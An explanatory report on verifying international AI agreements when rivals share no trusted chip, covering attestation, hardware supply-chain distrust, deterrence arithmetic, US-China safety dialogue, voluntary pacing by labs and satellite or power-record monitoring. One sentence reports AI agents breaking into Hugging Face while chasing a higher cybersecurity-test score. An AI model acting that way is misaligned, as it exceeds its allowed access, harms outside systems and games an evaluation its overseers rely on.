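# International AI agreements that do not depend on mutually trusted hardware

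## What a trusted hardware anchor is, and why rivals refuse to share one

An international AI agreement commits states to limits on how they, and the companies on their territory, build or use artificial intelligence. Some proposals would cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Others would forbid particular uses, such as fraud or help with biological weapons, or would require developers to register every system before anyone runs it. The practical difficulty with all of them is that a state that follows the rules wants to know whether its rivals do too.

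Most plans for verifying AI agreements begin with compute, meaning the specialised chips that run AI systems and the data centres that house them. Chips are physical, expensive and countable, but counting them does not show how they are used, and the same chips can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, observe that computing power is far more dual-use than the fissile material covered by nuclear treaties. An inspector therefore learns less from finding a hall full of AI chips than from finding enriched uranium, and still has to determine what the chips are doing.

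The field borrows two terms from cryptography. The *prover* is the party whose computers are being checked, and the *verifier* is the party that wants assurance about them. In an agreement between two powers, each plays both roles. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, assumes the worst about both. In its scenario, the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected. The verifier is also a government working with its companies, and it hopes to use the inspection to steal the prover's models, code and data. A workable scheme has to guard against both the cheating and the theft.

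### From a secret key to a belief

Suppose the verifier wants to know which software is running on a server in the prover's data centre. A report from the server's own software is weak evidence, because whoever controls the server can make it display anything. The standard remedy in commercial computing is *attestation*, in which a chip signs a statement about what it is or what it is running.

1. During manufacture, the maker places a secret key inside the chip, in circuitry designed to keep the key from ever leaving. The maker also signs a certificate declaring that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model.
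2. When the server starts, the chip computes a *hash* of the software it loads. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and changing a single character of the software produces a different one.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash, using its secret key. Because the number is new each time, the prover cannot replay an old answer.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, checks the certificate against the maker's own master key, and compares the hash with the hash of the software that the parties agreed on.

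If everything matches, the verifier knows for certain only that someone who holds the secret key signed this number and this hash. To conclude that the agreed software is running in that building, the verifier must also assume that no copy of the key exists outside the chip, that the chip fingerprinted the software it really loaded, and that the maker certified only real chips. None of the four steps tests these assumptions. The *hardware anchor*, or root of trust, is the component that the verifier has to trust in order to rely on any later check.

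Hashes have another use that needs no anchor. In a *hash commitment*, the prover gives the verifier the hash of a record when the record is made, but keeps the record itself. If the verifier later challenges that hash, the prover must produce a record that matches it. The prover cannot substitute an altered record, because nobody has a practical way to find two records with the same hash. The verifier cannot work out the contents from the hash, as long as the record includes enough random data to defeat guessing. Each side can compute the hash on its own machine. A commitment fixes what a record contains, but it does not show whether the record was true when the prover made it or whether the prover recorded everything.

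A party may hide AI chips or data centres from the agreement, which is known as *undeclared compute*. A verifier cannot get an attestation or commitment from a server it does not suspect exists, and better cryptography does not help. Cankaya, Kryś and their co-authors put this problem entirely outside the scope of their design.

### When the maker is the adversary

Attestation works well enough for ordinary customers. A bank that rents servers worries about hackers and perhaps about the cloud company, and it can treat the chip's maker as a neutral party with a reputation to protect. A state can't assume that a chip maker in a rival country is neutral, because the rival government can compel the company, infiltrate it or ask for its help.

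If the chip comes from the prover's own country, its maker could help the prover cheat. If the maker kept copies of the secret keys, the prover could sign anything on an ordinary laptop, including attestations of software that is not running anywhere. The maker could also certify keys that belong to no chip, or build a chip that fingerprints one program and runs another. The verifier's cryptographic checks would pass in every case.

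If the chip instead comes from the verifier's country, the verifier can believe the attestations, but the prover has installed a hostile power's device among its most valuable secrets. The device might copy data, report its location, or stop working on command. Choosing whose chip to use therefore only decides which side carries the risk. A chip from a third country involves a third government, and both rivals would have to trust its loyalty and its ability to keep their spies out of the factory. Cankaya thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

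### How China and the United States treat each other's chips

The most telling recent example of this, though an imperfect one, is the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (a backdoor is a hidden means of access). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, which had by then produced a bill, the Chip Security Act. It told Nvidia to submit proof, according to *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia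 over H20 chip security risks* (Xinhua, 2025).

Nvidia denied the charge at once. It added in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", a statement aimed at Washington as much as at Beijing. No such statement could have satisfied the regulator, because a company cannot prove that something is absent from its product by saying so, and it might not know what an intelligence service had slipped into its supply chain.

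Beijing then discouraged firms from buying the H20. By August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms, warning most strongly against using the chip for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That emphasis suggests a real security worry, although a government trying to protect its own chipmakers would probably also start with public buyers.

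A broader measure followed in November. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, described guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters's sources could not say whether the guidance applied nationwide, but its potential reach was large because most Chinese data centres have received some state money.

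The direction has held since then, with exceptions. In June 2026 Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. Constantin (2026) reported in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that local suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the network's core technology, including AI chips. Yet in August China let in limited numbers of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, under case-by-case licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

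Meanwhile, a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), though Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand.

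American measures against Chinese AI chips rest on different grounds. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, warned companies that using certain Chinese AI chips risks breaking American law. It named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The bureau said these chips had probably been developed or produced in violation of US export controls, and did not allege backdoors. The rule of November 2026 makes it harder for foreign factories to accept advanced designs from companies that Washington has not approved. AsiaOne reports that Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, has suspended some advanced Chinese orders and steers those customers towards much older processes.

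This record mixes fear of sabotage with industrial policy and export control, and only the fear of sabotage is directly about trust. Chinese companies also still want American chips. They remain "heavily dependent on the most frontier Nvidia chips", according to James Chai, a researcher in Singapore quoted by ChinaTechNews in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). But buying a chip to do calculations is different from accepting its signature as evidence. A Chinese firm can run Nvidia chips in a closed building and check that the results are right, while its government refuses to let those same chips report on it to Washington. The H20 affair is the best evidence here because the regulator objected to locating chips and switching them off remotely, which many verification plans would have an anchor do. The evidence on the American side is thinner. There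 has been no comparable dispute over an attestation from a Huawei chip, because nobody has yet asked Washington to accept one.

### Why inspection does not settle the matter

Inspecting the chips may not resolve the rivals' distrust. Ilhan and colleagues (2026) surveyed the methods for verifying a chip during design and fabrication and, as Cankaya and colleagues report, found that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. A block of circuitry that the chip's designer bought from another firm could be malicious, someone could swap the silicon inside the package, or the factory could alter the dopants, the traces of other elements that give each part of the silicon its electrical behaviour. None of these problems can be patched once the chip is in use.

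Researchers have demonstrated a dopant attack that adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so a chip can match its blueprint exactly and still fail to behave as designed. Cankaya calls the attack nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Close inspection also tends to destroy the chip, so inspectors examine only a sample, and the data centre runs on chips they have not examined.

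Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust to examine a warhead. According to Cankaya, they failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips. Cankaya therefore adopts the rule that a party should never trust a processor it did not fabricate and assemble at home, however many inspections the device has passed. Few of the chips in American data centres would meet this standard, because Nvidia relies on TSMC for fabrication. A small device that only computes and compares hashes could meet it far more easily than an AI chip could.

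A mutually trusted processor may still be possible. Combining several techniques might work better than using any one alone, and transparent design and manufacture would help. But two rivals that want a treaty soon cannot count on having such a processor.

### How much detection is enough

Verification does not have to catch everything. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Cankaya takes the condition from work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell on *covert adversaries*, parties who will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Write *p* for the chance of detection, *C* for the cost of being caught and *G* for the gain from cheating. Cheating is deterred when

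*p* × *C* > *G*.

As an invented example, suppose a secret project is worth 10 units to the state that runs it, and exposure would lose that state 50 through sanctions and the collapse of the agreement. Deterring the project then requires a chance of detection above 10/50, or 20%. Suppose also that the verifier examines one in every thousand workload records, chosen at random, and recognises every violation it examines. A project that leaves 1,000 illicit records escapes detection with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance of detection is therefore about 63% and the expected loss about 32, so the project is not worth starting. A project that leaves only 100 illicit records has about a 9.5% chance of detection and an expected loss of just under 5. The state would go ahead if this smaller project were still worth 10, but not if it were worth only 1 or 2. Sparse checks can therefore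 be enough when the gain grows with the amount of cheating, but they work poorly when a small amount of cheating brings a large gain.

If the records depend on an anchor that the prover has secretly compromised, every record the verifier samples is a forgery that passes. The chance of detection, *p*, falls to zero, even if the verifier examines every record instead of one in a thousand. The verifier's belief that the anchor is probably sound doesn't deter the prover, because deterrence depends on the prover's own estimate of the risk, and the prover knows whether it holds the keys. Undeclared compute also defeats sampling. If the forbidden work runs in a hidden building, sampling the declared records finds nothing, and *p* is just the chance that somebody finds the building.

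The penalty for being caught is also less certain than it looks. A hash mismatch may mean cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray, and the mismatch alone does not show which. If the accused state can pass off half of its exposures as malfunctions, the effective penalty in the example falls from 50 to 25 and the required chance of detection doubles to 40%. But treating every fault as a violation would wreck the agreement, so Cankaya wants the parties to settle in advance how an investigation proceeds and how it ends.

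Even certain detection would not deter a state that expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose by being caught. A state that expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive may well reason this way. Deterring it requires increasing the loss or reducing the gain, for instance by detecting the project early enough that it yields little.

### Five levels of trust

Ways to check compliance with an agreement differ in how much each side must take on trust about hardware. The scale below is original to this report.

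| Trust level | Where assurance comes from | Whose hardware a party must believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody checks anyone else | Nobody's |
| 1 | Outside observation, or people | At most its own instruments |
| 2 | A device on which one party relies and which the other must tolerate | For one party, the device; the other lives with the risk |
| 3 | Separate devices that check each other | Only its own |
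| 4 | One processor on which both parties rely | The shared processor |

The levels rank how much trust in hardware the parties share, and a higher level does not mean a better arrangement. At level 1, a state may use its *national technical means*, which are ways of gathering evidence without the other side's permission, such as satellites. It may also send inspectors or listen to insiders. People can lie or make mistakes, but nobody has to trust a foreign chip. The H20 dispute belongs at level 2, because the seller might accept what the chip reports, while the buyer has to tolerate a device it suspects.

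The step from level 3 to level 4 is the largest on the scale. At level 3, each party brings a processor that it trusts and the other does not. Both processors run on the same data, and each party compares the results. To cheat, a party has to make the other's processor produce a plausible wrong answer. At level 4, either party can deceive the other by compromising the one shared processor, because the other has no results of its own to compare.

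How much access a verifier needs depends partly on the agreement's rules. A coarse rule, such as a ban on giant training runs, covers activity that occupies many chips and uses a lot of electricity for a long time, so a verifier can learn much about it without reading any files. Breaking a fine rule, such as a ban on certain uses of a permitted model, leaves no such trace, because the forbidden job runs on the same chips and the same model as permitted ones. Cankaya regards this as the hardest violation to detect. Totals such as the amount of computation spent on training, or the share of chips engaged in it, reveal almost nothing about the violation, and Cankaya concludes that the verifier needs evidence that can identify every individual workload. Someone's device has to collect that evidence inside the data centre.

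## Parallel national safety measures that nobody else checks

The simplest way to avoid disputes over whose device goes into a data centre is to ask for no evidence from inside it. Each state makes its own AI industry safer and tells the other something about what it has done, and the other decides whether to believe it. This is trust level 0, roughly where the United States and China are now.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposes this as a deliberate policy in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), calling it "AI safety in parallel". He thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, but that each government has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI under control. The two governments would make the important decisions separately and out of self-interest,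 and would talk to each other so that both do this better.

### What each state does at home, and what crosses the border

China already has a regulatory system to build on. Its regulators make developers register and test their models, while experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. The early rules mainly protected the state's control over online information. Later rules cover companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated content and, more recently, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

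The American system is mostly voluntary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on official US-Chinese talks about AI safety, describes how five leading developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models. CAISI can make recommendations but cannot block a release. A June 2026 executive order added a classified test of hacking ability. It also encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it.

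Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries, where the officials who know how to test a model are usually not the ones who can stop it. China still has no agency with a clear mandate to judge the risks of the most advanced models. This limits parallel safety measures even if the two countries trust each other, because a government can't keep a promise that none of its agencies can enforce.

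Sheehan wants the two sides to exchange warnings about new threats and methods for detecting and reducing dangerous abilities. Officials would do some of this in a government dialogue, and experts from outside government could discuss less sensitive matters in Track II meetings. Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable subjects is how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. American researchers have worked on technical safety for longer, while Chinese officials have more practice at running a regulatory system.

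Some of this knowledge also helps people build more capable AI. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share a technique if it improves safety much more than capability. If a method makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

These measures do not require a shared chip, because each government tests its own country's models on machines it chooses, and governments exchange only conversation and documents. The Chinese government could not use the H20 chip without letting a device it distrusted into its data centres, but it can read an American document on testing at no risk, even if it believes none of it.

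### What a declaration is worth

A state that checks its own laboratories with people and equipment it trusts gains *self-assurance*. This assurance can be strong because a government can seize files, question engineers and prosecute those who lie, which are powers no foreign inspector is likely to get. If the government distrusts an imported chip, it can repeat a test on a domestic one.

Safety measures that nobody else checks may reassure the government that runs them, but they do little to reassure others. Suppose Beijing tells Washington that every large Chinese developer has tested its models for help with biological weapons. Beijing may have excellent evidence, but Washington has only the statement, which Beijing could have made just as easily if it were false. The statement might also be sincere but wrong, because a laboratory fooled its regulator or the regulator did not know what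 to look for. Deterrence, as explained earlier, depends on the chance of detection, and a declaration adds almost nothing to the chance that spies, satellites and insiders already provide.

Sheehan accepts this and says that the process does not depend on trust. The talks can build confidence in the other side's understanding. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans shouldn't take their word for it, but over several meetings they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about the problem. An official who has never seen a proper test will struggle to discuss how such tests go wrong. These discussions provide real evidence of competence but only weak evidence of how a state will act, because it can understand a danger and run the risk anyway.

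Secrecy further weakens the evidence Beijing can use to judge whether American testing is serious. Asia Society notes that administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluation reports while they implemented the executive order. The order's benchmark is also secret, for the sensible reason that a published threshold could reveal what American agencies know about hacking.

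### When belief is enough

A simple game shows how much depends on what each state believes about the other. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The numbers in the table are invented. Each number is the result for the state choosing that row, and higher is better. The rival faces the same table.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 1 |
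| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

In this version, a state prefers joint restraint to every other outcome. Racing alone brings an advantage, but the risk of an accident makes it worth less than joint restraint. The worst outcome for a state is to hold back while its rival races.

Let *q* be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then gives an average of 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*. Racing gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is at least as good when

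1 + 3*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means *q* ≥ 1/2.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. If each state thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back, both hold back, and neither has a reason to change course. If each expects the other to race, both race, which is also stable. Two governments with identical, peaceful preferences can therefore end up racing purely because of what they believe about each other.

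Here talking can help, even without proof. Suppose Washington begins by giving a 40% chance that Beijing will restrain, which is too low. Suppose also that a government that means to restrain can give a detailed, convincing account of its safety work 80% of the time, and a government that means to race can do so 40% of the time. After hearing a convincing account, Washington should raise its estimate to

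(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 57%,

which is enough to make restraint worthwhile. But if a racing government could give the same account 60% of the time, the estimate would reach only 47% and Washington would still race. Sheehan's dialogue therefore matters most when the two sides are already close to the threshold and bluffing is hard.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 because the winner expects a decisive economic or military lead. Racing then gives 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is exactly 1 more than restraint whatever *q* is. Both states therefore race, although both would prefer joint restraint. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, which brings 5 while restraint brings 4. Restraint now requires some way to catch and punish a state that races. An expected penalty of 2 for racing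 alone would reduce its value to 3 and restore the assurance game, but nobody at level 0 can impose that penalty.

The change between the two games is gradual. When racing alone is worth 3.5, a state does at least as well by restraining only if its rival restrains with a probability of at least two thirds. At 3.9 the required probability is about 91%, at 4 it is 100%, and above 4 racing is better whatever the rival does. As AI becomes more powerful, declarations must therefore be more convincing to justify restraint, and beyond some point no declaration can justify it. Nobody knows the true payoffs, and each state also has to guess which game its rival thinks it is playing.

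Some measures avoid the problem because they benefit a state whatever its rival does. The clearest example is protecting model weights, the numbers from training that make up a finished model, since anyone who copies them has the model. If better protection lowers a state's payoff by 1 but prevents 2 in expected losses from theft, it adds 1 to the state's payoff in every cell of the table, and the state should adopt it whether the other side shows restraint or races. Tests that keep a model from helping terrorists probably belong here too, as long as they are cheap.

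A state may even gain by helping a rival with such measures. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to two conditions: both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. These measures make a race less dangerous but do not slow it, because a state that has secured its model weights can train the next model as fast as before.

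### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in cooperating with a rival on safety research. The research might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research against these dangers and find two areas easier to share.

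Shared protocols, such as common safety procedures and reporting standards, are one promising area for cooperation. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little, though states may try to bend the standards in their own favour. Rivals could also agree on how to judge the security of model weights while each keeps its defences secret. The other promising area is research on verification. A method for checking how much computation a training run used probably does not make anyone's model stronger, but it could reveal details of hardware, and a partner might hide a flaw in the method that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

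Shared infrastructure carries more risk, because a computing cluster or software package built for safety research can also serve other purposes. Shared evaluations, which test what a model can do, also carry more risk. Testers often have to draw out a model's best performance, and their methods can improve the model in ordinary work. A developer can also use a precise score for a dangerous ability as a target. Tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share than tests of hacking ability.

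This complicates Sheehan's proposal to begin with tests for dangerous abilities. The two positions are compatible only if the talks stay fairly general. Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, is one of Bucknall's co-authors. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before the public can. He would not have them explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive material or share specialist biological data. Sheehan likewise suggests moving to broader approaches if technical detail proves too risky. But the more general the talks become, the more easily a racing government can sound convincing.

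### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted relief from export controls. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

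Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new government dialogue. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis.

After a second summit, in Washington in September, both governments issued written statements. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), provides for a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with a meeting by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

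Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what information each side would have to give. In July 2026, for example, AI agents from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether Washington should report such a case to Beijing. An obvious next step would be to agree on a common definition of an AI incident, one of the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for rivals to develop together. A message through the channel would still be only a declaration, but it could prevent a mistake in a crisis, when both sides want to know whether an attack was deliberate.

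The third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced the broadest promise, but also the least documented. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was one official's account in an interview, whereas both governments had published statements in September. Neither government has explained how the military promise will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

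The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be "involved". An officer who approves a computer's list of targets after a two-second glance would meet that standard. Nobody outside the command post could tell that glance from a careful review, and no army will invite its rival in to watch. The promise is probably only as reliable as each army's own wish to stay in control of its weapons, which may be strong but owes little to the agreement.

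### Companies that slow down alone

Developers face much the same choice as states. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), staff of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement had 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

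The signatories' complaint fits an assurance game as well as it fits the prisoner's dilemma described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In both games above, a player who is sure that the other will race gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. The companies' reluctance to go first therefore does not show whether they would hold back if they could see everyone else doing so. Their request for tools suggests that many of them think they would.

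Two companies have slowed down on their own to some extent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. Then on 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had chosen, without such an incident, to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons were better protection of the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

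The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay as pushing back dangerous abilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect was small because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. If the model is about right, Anthropic gave up some commercial position but hardly any of the American lead over China.

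Another of Amodei's commitments may do more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule while AI increasingly speeds up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

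These results come from one forecasting model and have wide uncertainty, but they suggest that voluntary delay by one company is unlikely to substitute for an agreement. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead allows, so China would probably have to slow down too. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China, but he rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

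A company's restraint also raises the problem of self-assurance. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as an employee. They could confirm a delay to the American public, but a Chinese official who suspects that the whole announcement is staged would have only the word of the company and the evaluators.

### Whether to talk first or press first

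Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, expects little from any of this. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit, he argues that Beijing's main fear is falling further behind the United States. He thinks China treats safety talks as a way to get American technology, and cites Geneva as evidence. Chinese strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese leaders also haven't lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow took only nine months to sign their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear testing.

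McGuire concludes that China will not accept limits while it thinks it can catch up, that nobody could verify such limits, and that China would be unlikely to keep them. He argues that the United States should hold narrow talks on safety while tightening export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24 months. If China felt far behind and feared superior American AI, it would have reason to negotiate and comply.

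Singer replies that China has changed since Geneva. Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously, and Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. This shows that China has people who could hold a useful technical conversation, which was missing in 2024, but not that Beijing would hold back a valuable model because of what they found. Singer told ThePrint that Chinese officials, in turn, have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. They have reason to ask, because the American system is voluntary.

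The two camps are closer than they sound. McGuire, Singer and Sheehan all want talks confined to safety, and all refuse to trade chips for Chinese promises. McGuire's argument is mainly about binding limits, which Sheehan doesn't expect soon either. Parallel safety measures can work even if McGuire is right about Beijing's motives, as long as they are measures China would want anyway. McGuire had predicted that neither country would willingly give up the advantages of military AI outside nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen promise doesn't refute him, because keeping a human involved gives up very little.

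McGuire's remedy, a wider American lead, might make China more willing to hold back, but it would also raise the United States' expected payoff from racing alone, perhaps from 3 to 5 in the game. The United States would then have less reason to hold back itself. McGuire expects that China, if it were that far behind, would settle for even modest limits on American AI. Such a deal might be easier to reach, but it would do little about a dangerous accident in an American laboratory.

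## Satellites, power records and insiders

At trust level 1, a government that doubts a rival's declarations can check them itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways of catching a state that trains a forbidden model or runs an unauthorised data centre. It classes five of them as national technical means: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

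### What the records show, and who keeps them

Remote sensing means observing from a distance, mostly by satellite. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, routinely uses satellite images to check what states report and plan its visits. Private groups do similar work. The Open Nuclear Network, for example, used commercial satellite images to show new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

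A large AI data centre also looks different from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide by a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists three features that together identify one: cooling units with large fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Infrared sensors can also detect the buildings' heat. A commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which is probably fine enough to distinguish individual buildings.

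Satellite images can also contradict a declaration. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this with an image taken 18 days earlier, when builders had not finished the foundations. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but anyone relying on the press release would have misjudged the project's progress by months.

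Satellites can't identify a data centre if nothing visible from outside distinguishes it from other buildings. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. A state that wants to hide a site can build it underground and pump the heat into a large body of water.

In energy monitoring, a verifier looks for electricity use that no declared activity explains. Economists have similarly questioned China's growth figures by comparing reported output with energy consumption. A verifier that knew how much power reached a data centre could estimate how much computation it performed, but would have to steal the grid operator's records or place its own sensors near the power lines. The prover could put the data centre inside a power plant so that the electricity never crosses the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements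 About AI Development* (2025) points out that military reactors, such as those on some aircraft carriers, can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might produce substantial power covertly.

Generators at the site are easier to count. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines. The company had permission for 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and began dismantling the extra turbines after residents complained.

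Customs data can reveal a surge of AI chips into a region whose known data centres don't need them. The precedent is Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks arms exports before and after shipment to confirm the goods stay with the approved buyer. Smugglers can mislabel chips, but domestic production is the larger gap, because chips made and used in the same country never pass through customs. China's move towards domestic chips therefore makes foreign customs records less useful for monitoring it.

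Comparing world production of AI chips with known ownership puts a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Analysts could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill ten sites of 100,000 chips each.

The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests adapting anti-money-laundering methods to find rogue data centres. American banks, for example, must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and in the early 2010s one such report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. The post also describes a tool, built by acquaintances of its writer, that uses Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate how much computing capacity the country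 has. However, a buyer can hide behind shell companies, and a bank in a cheating state is unlikely to report its own government to a rival.

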